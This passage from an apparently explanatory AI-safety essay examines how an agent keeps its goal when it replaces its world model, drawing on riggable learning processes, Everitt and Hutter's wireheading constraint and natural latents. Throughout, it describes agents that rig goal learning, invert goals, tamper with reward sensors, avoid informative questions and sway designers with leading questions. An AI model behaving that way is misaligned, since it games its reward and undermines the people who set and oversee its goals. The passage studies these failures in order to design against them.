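In the last row, the child picks a career by picking a parent, and asks the mother. If asking her reduced the child's reward by 1, the child would still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 that follows from asking the father. Yet going out of its way to ask her only loses the child reward, whichever career is right. The corridor agent would have the same incentive if one designer would say "the right end" and another "three steps from the left end". If the agent starts at the left end, the first answer is worth 0.6 to it and the second 0.7.

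In the middle row, the child can't change the odds that either career is the right one. But in a world where the parents disagree, the right career depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the world determines it.

An unriggable process can still let an agent swap its goal for an easier one, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white and should make white win, or plays black and should make black win. Before the toss, the agent can invert the goal it will receive without changing which side it will play. The chance that its goal is for white to win is one half whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent inverts the goal, it has to lose, which is much easier than winning.

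*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) proposes a stricter condition that excludes this trick. No action may change the expected probability that a goal is the right one, even when we assume some further fact. If we assume that the coin lands heads, the probability that white should win is 1 if the agent leaves its goal alone and 0 if it inverts the goal, so the condition forbids the inversion.

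Armstrong and colleagues also give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent has to maximise whatever reward function someone writes on a piece of paper in an hour. The agent can write the function itself. If it instead has to maximise the function someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing its own achieves nothing. For the corridor, the goal would be the cell the designers would have named without the agent's involvement.

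Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so this method requires the designers to settle a great deal in advance and to define terms such as "asking" and "parent". This partly brings back the original problem for an agent in an ontological crisis, because "the designers" and "would have named" also belong to a model that the agent may replace.

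Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the agent's actions instead. Their agent treats its reward signal as evidence about an unknown true utility function. It makes two predictions about the reward r in each state s. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show r, allowing for any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of s is r, according to the agent's current beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if

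B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. If the agent fixes its sensor to show 1, for example, B(1 | s) is 1 while C(1 | s) is usually lower, so the rule forbids the action.

By Bayes' rule, the agent's new probability for a utility function u is C(u)C(r | s, u)/C(r | s). When the agent averages this over the rewards it expects to see, B(r | s) cancels C(r | s), and the result is C(u), the probability it started with. The value of a permitted action a therefore reduces to

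Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

where the sum runs over states and utility functions. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, but it can't gain by planning to be convinced of something.

Suppose a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores a loss as 1. Both score an undecided game as 0. Without the constraint, the agent's best plan is to lose and make its sensor show 1. Only the second function fits that evidence, so the agent expects to become certain of it and values the plan at 1. The constraint forbids this plan. Losing without manipulating the sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent tries not to lose.

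The rule is attractive because the designers don't have to list the ways of tampering or detect them in the agent's internal state. However, the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that B and C agree whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee that agreement, and they list ontology identification as another open problem. Their utility functions assign numbers to the states of a given model, so replacing the model leaves C undefined too.

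### Goals that any good model can express

Designers could also restrict goals to ones that are sure to have a translation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a latent variable in an old model can be translated into a new one when three conditions hold. First, both models give the same probabilities to a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂. Second, each model has a latent variable that satisfies *mediation*, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know its value. Third, the old latent variable Λ also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either observable alone determines it, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because we can estimate it from any fairly large portion of the gas, and the detailed states of two distant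 portions are nearly independent once we know it.

The theorem says that Λ is guaranteed to be a function of the new model's latent variable, whichever mediating variable the new model uses, if and only if Λ is a natural latent. In the exact case, we can prove both directions briefly:

- Suppose Λ is a natural latent, and let N be the new model's latent variable. Once we fix N, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of its own copy only if it doesn't vary. Each value of N therefore comes with a single value of Λ.
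- Suppose instead that the translation is guaranteed. The new model may use X₁ itself as its latent variable, because X₁ can't vary with X₂ once we know X₁. Λ must therefore be a function of X₁. The same argument applies to X₂, so Λ satisfies redundancy.

The theorem also has an approximate version. Once we know N, the remaining uncertainty about Λ is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. We measure this uncertainty by *entropy*, the expected log loss of the best possible forecast.

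The door with two sensors, each wrong 10% of the time, fails this test. The state of the door, Z, satisfies mediation exactly, but one reading leaves

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.47 bits

of uncertainty about it. The bound is twice that, 0.94 bits, and the uncertainty was only 1 bit before any reading. The guarantee is therefore almost worthless, which is why a rival model could use the first sensor's reading in place of the door.

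More sensors fix this. Suppose we split eighteen sensors into two groups of nine. Either group alone leaves about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the door, so the latent variable of any qualifying model must carry nearly all the information about the door, leaving at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty. One sensor's reading no longer qualifies, because the other eight in its group would still be correlated with the second group.

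The theorem requires the models to agree about X₁ and X₂. Under the improvement requirement, the agent changes models because their predictions differ, but the models may still agree about those two observables. For example, atomic and nuclear physics could make the same predictions about a diamond's hardness and sparkle while disagreeing about radioactivity. However, in the discussion of the forum version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the theorem isn't always robust when the models agree only approximately. They think a variant based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction partly avoids this problem.

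Many things that people value may have no natural latent. Two separate sets of observations would each have to reveal the thing almost completely, and there may not be even one set that reveals a stranger's happiness that well. A commenter in the same discussion notes that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. Restricting goals to natural latents would exclude these things, however much they matter to the agent's designers.

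*Condensation*, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, covers more cases by giving a model a separate latent variable for each group of observables. *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. The general guarantee is weaker because matching a concept may also require the variables for larger groups that contain its own. The exact version still requires each observable to determine, by itself, every latent variable that contributes to it, so it doesn't help with hidden happiness.

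Even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, nothing makes the agent use it. Redundancy also makes the majority reading almost as good a natural latent as the door, since with nine sensors it is wrong about the door on only about one day in 1,100. An agent that takes the majority reading as its goal will behave well until it finds a way to tamper with five sensors.

### Acting under several translations

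If several translations meet these conditions, the agent could keep every one that scores within a set margin of the best, and take an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under all of them. Suppose the agent keeps both "the door is locked" and "sensor 1 shows locked" as translations of its goal. When both sensors show "unlocked", turning the key is good under both translations. Tampering with sensor 1 takes effort and doesn't lock the door, so it is worse than doing nothing under the first translation, and the rule forbids it.

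The margin is hard to choose. In the corridor, we score each translation by how well the readings of the old and new cells match. With the noisy sensor, each mismatched cell lowers the score by 3.54 bits. Of the 1,024 translations, 8 match every reading, and all 8 make the right end the only goal. If the margin is 3 bits, the agent keeps only these 8 and walks from the left end to cell 5, which is worth 0.6 under each of them.

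If the margin is raised by one bit, to 4 bits, the agent also keeps the 72 translations with one mismatched cell. In 24 of these, the mismatched cell is the right end, so no cell in the corridor counts as the goal, and every step has a downside and no benefit. No walk is acceptable under all 80 translations, so the agent never moves.

Doing nothing can also be harmful. When sensor 1 shows "locked" and sensor 2 shows "unlocked", the two interpretations of the door goal differ on whether the agent should turn the key, so it may leave the door unlocked. It would be even worse for a guard to wait for complete agreement during a theft.

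The agent could avoid paralysis by averaging over translations instead. If it halves a translation's weight for each bit of mismatch, it gives the right end about a 79% probability of being the goal. Walking there is worth about 0.39 and staying at the left end about 0.07, so the agent walks.

An agent that averages over possible goals, however, can still favor the one that is easier to achieve. Armstrong imagines an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths, and that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The cake has an expected utility of 0.5 and the deaths have 1.5, so it causes the deaths. If it can ask which goal is right but already knows that the answer will be "cake", it doesn't ask, because it would then bake the cake for a utility of 1 instead of the 1.5 it expects now.

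Armstrong and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a small simulation of the career example. Both parents would have said "doctor", but an agent that asked neither of them still assigned equal probability to the two careers. It went straight for the banker's money, expecting a reward of 4.9, but received −0.1 under the correct reward function. An agent with the uninfluenceable version of the learning process used what it already knew about the answer, went for the stethoscope and received 0.9.

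With an uninfluenceable process, asking becomes worthwhile when the agent doesn't know the answer. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the two interpretations of the door goal on a day when sensor 1 shows "locked" and sensor 2 shows "unlocked". Suppose also that turning the key carries a penalty of 0.1, as before, and that the sensors then take new readings.

| Action | If the door matters | If sensor 1 matters | Average |
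|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Turn the key | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Ask, then do whichever is better | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The agent should therefore ask the people who set the goal which reading they meant, as long as asking costs less than 0.1. Their answer would also end the paralysis in this case.

Programmers may not always be able to say what their goal covers. Those who have never heard of neutrons can't say whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond until someone explains isotopes, and the explanation may affect their answer. Armstrong lists several ways for an agent to get the answer it prefers, such as asking leading questions, using ambiguous words, or waiting until people are tired. Designers could have someone with no stake in the answer ask the questions. If the agent asks them, its goal has to depend on what people would have said without its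 influence.

### Which conditions cover which premises

Each of the four premises of the original argument needs a different combination of these conditions, and some gaps remain.

| Premise | Conditions that support it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A change made only for convenience does not improve prediction | Learning the model before applying the goal, and comparing every candidate with the best known model | Someone has to propose good models, and the learning period has to be long enough |
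| 2. A model that predicts better also settles what the goal refers to | Goals on natural latents, an uninfluenceable choice of translation, and questions to the designers where translations disagree | The terms that define the questions and the designers need translating too |
| 3. The scored observations bear on everything the goal is about | Goals on natural latents, which leave at least two good traces in the observations | Valued things that leave no such traces |
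| 4. The agent cannot raise the score except by predicting better | Utility calculated from the learned model, which gives the agent a reason to keep its sensors working | Experiments that someone else chooses, and an instrument the agent can't reach |

The conditions for premise 2 depend on one another. A natural latent ensures that a translation exists, and an uninfluenceable process stops the agent from choosing a different translation because it is easier. Everitt and Hutter's constraint does not cover premise 4, because it protects only the evidence about which utility function is right. The agent could obey it and still pace between cells 3 and 4 to raise the score of the one-cell model, since pacing provides no evidence about what its designers want.
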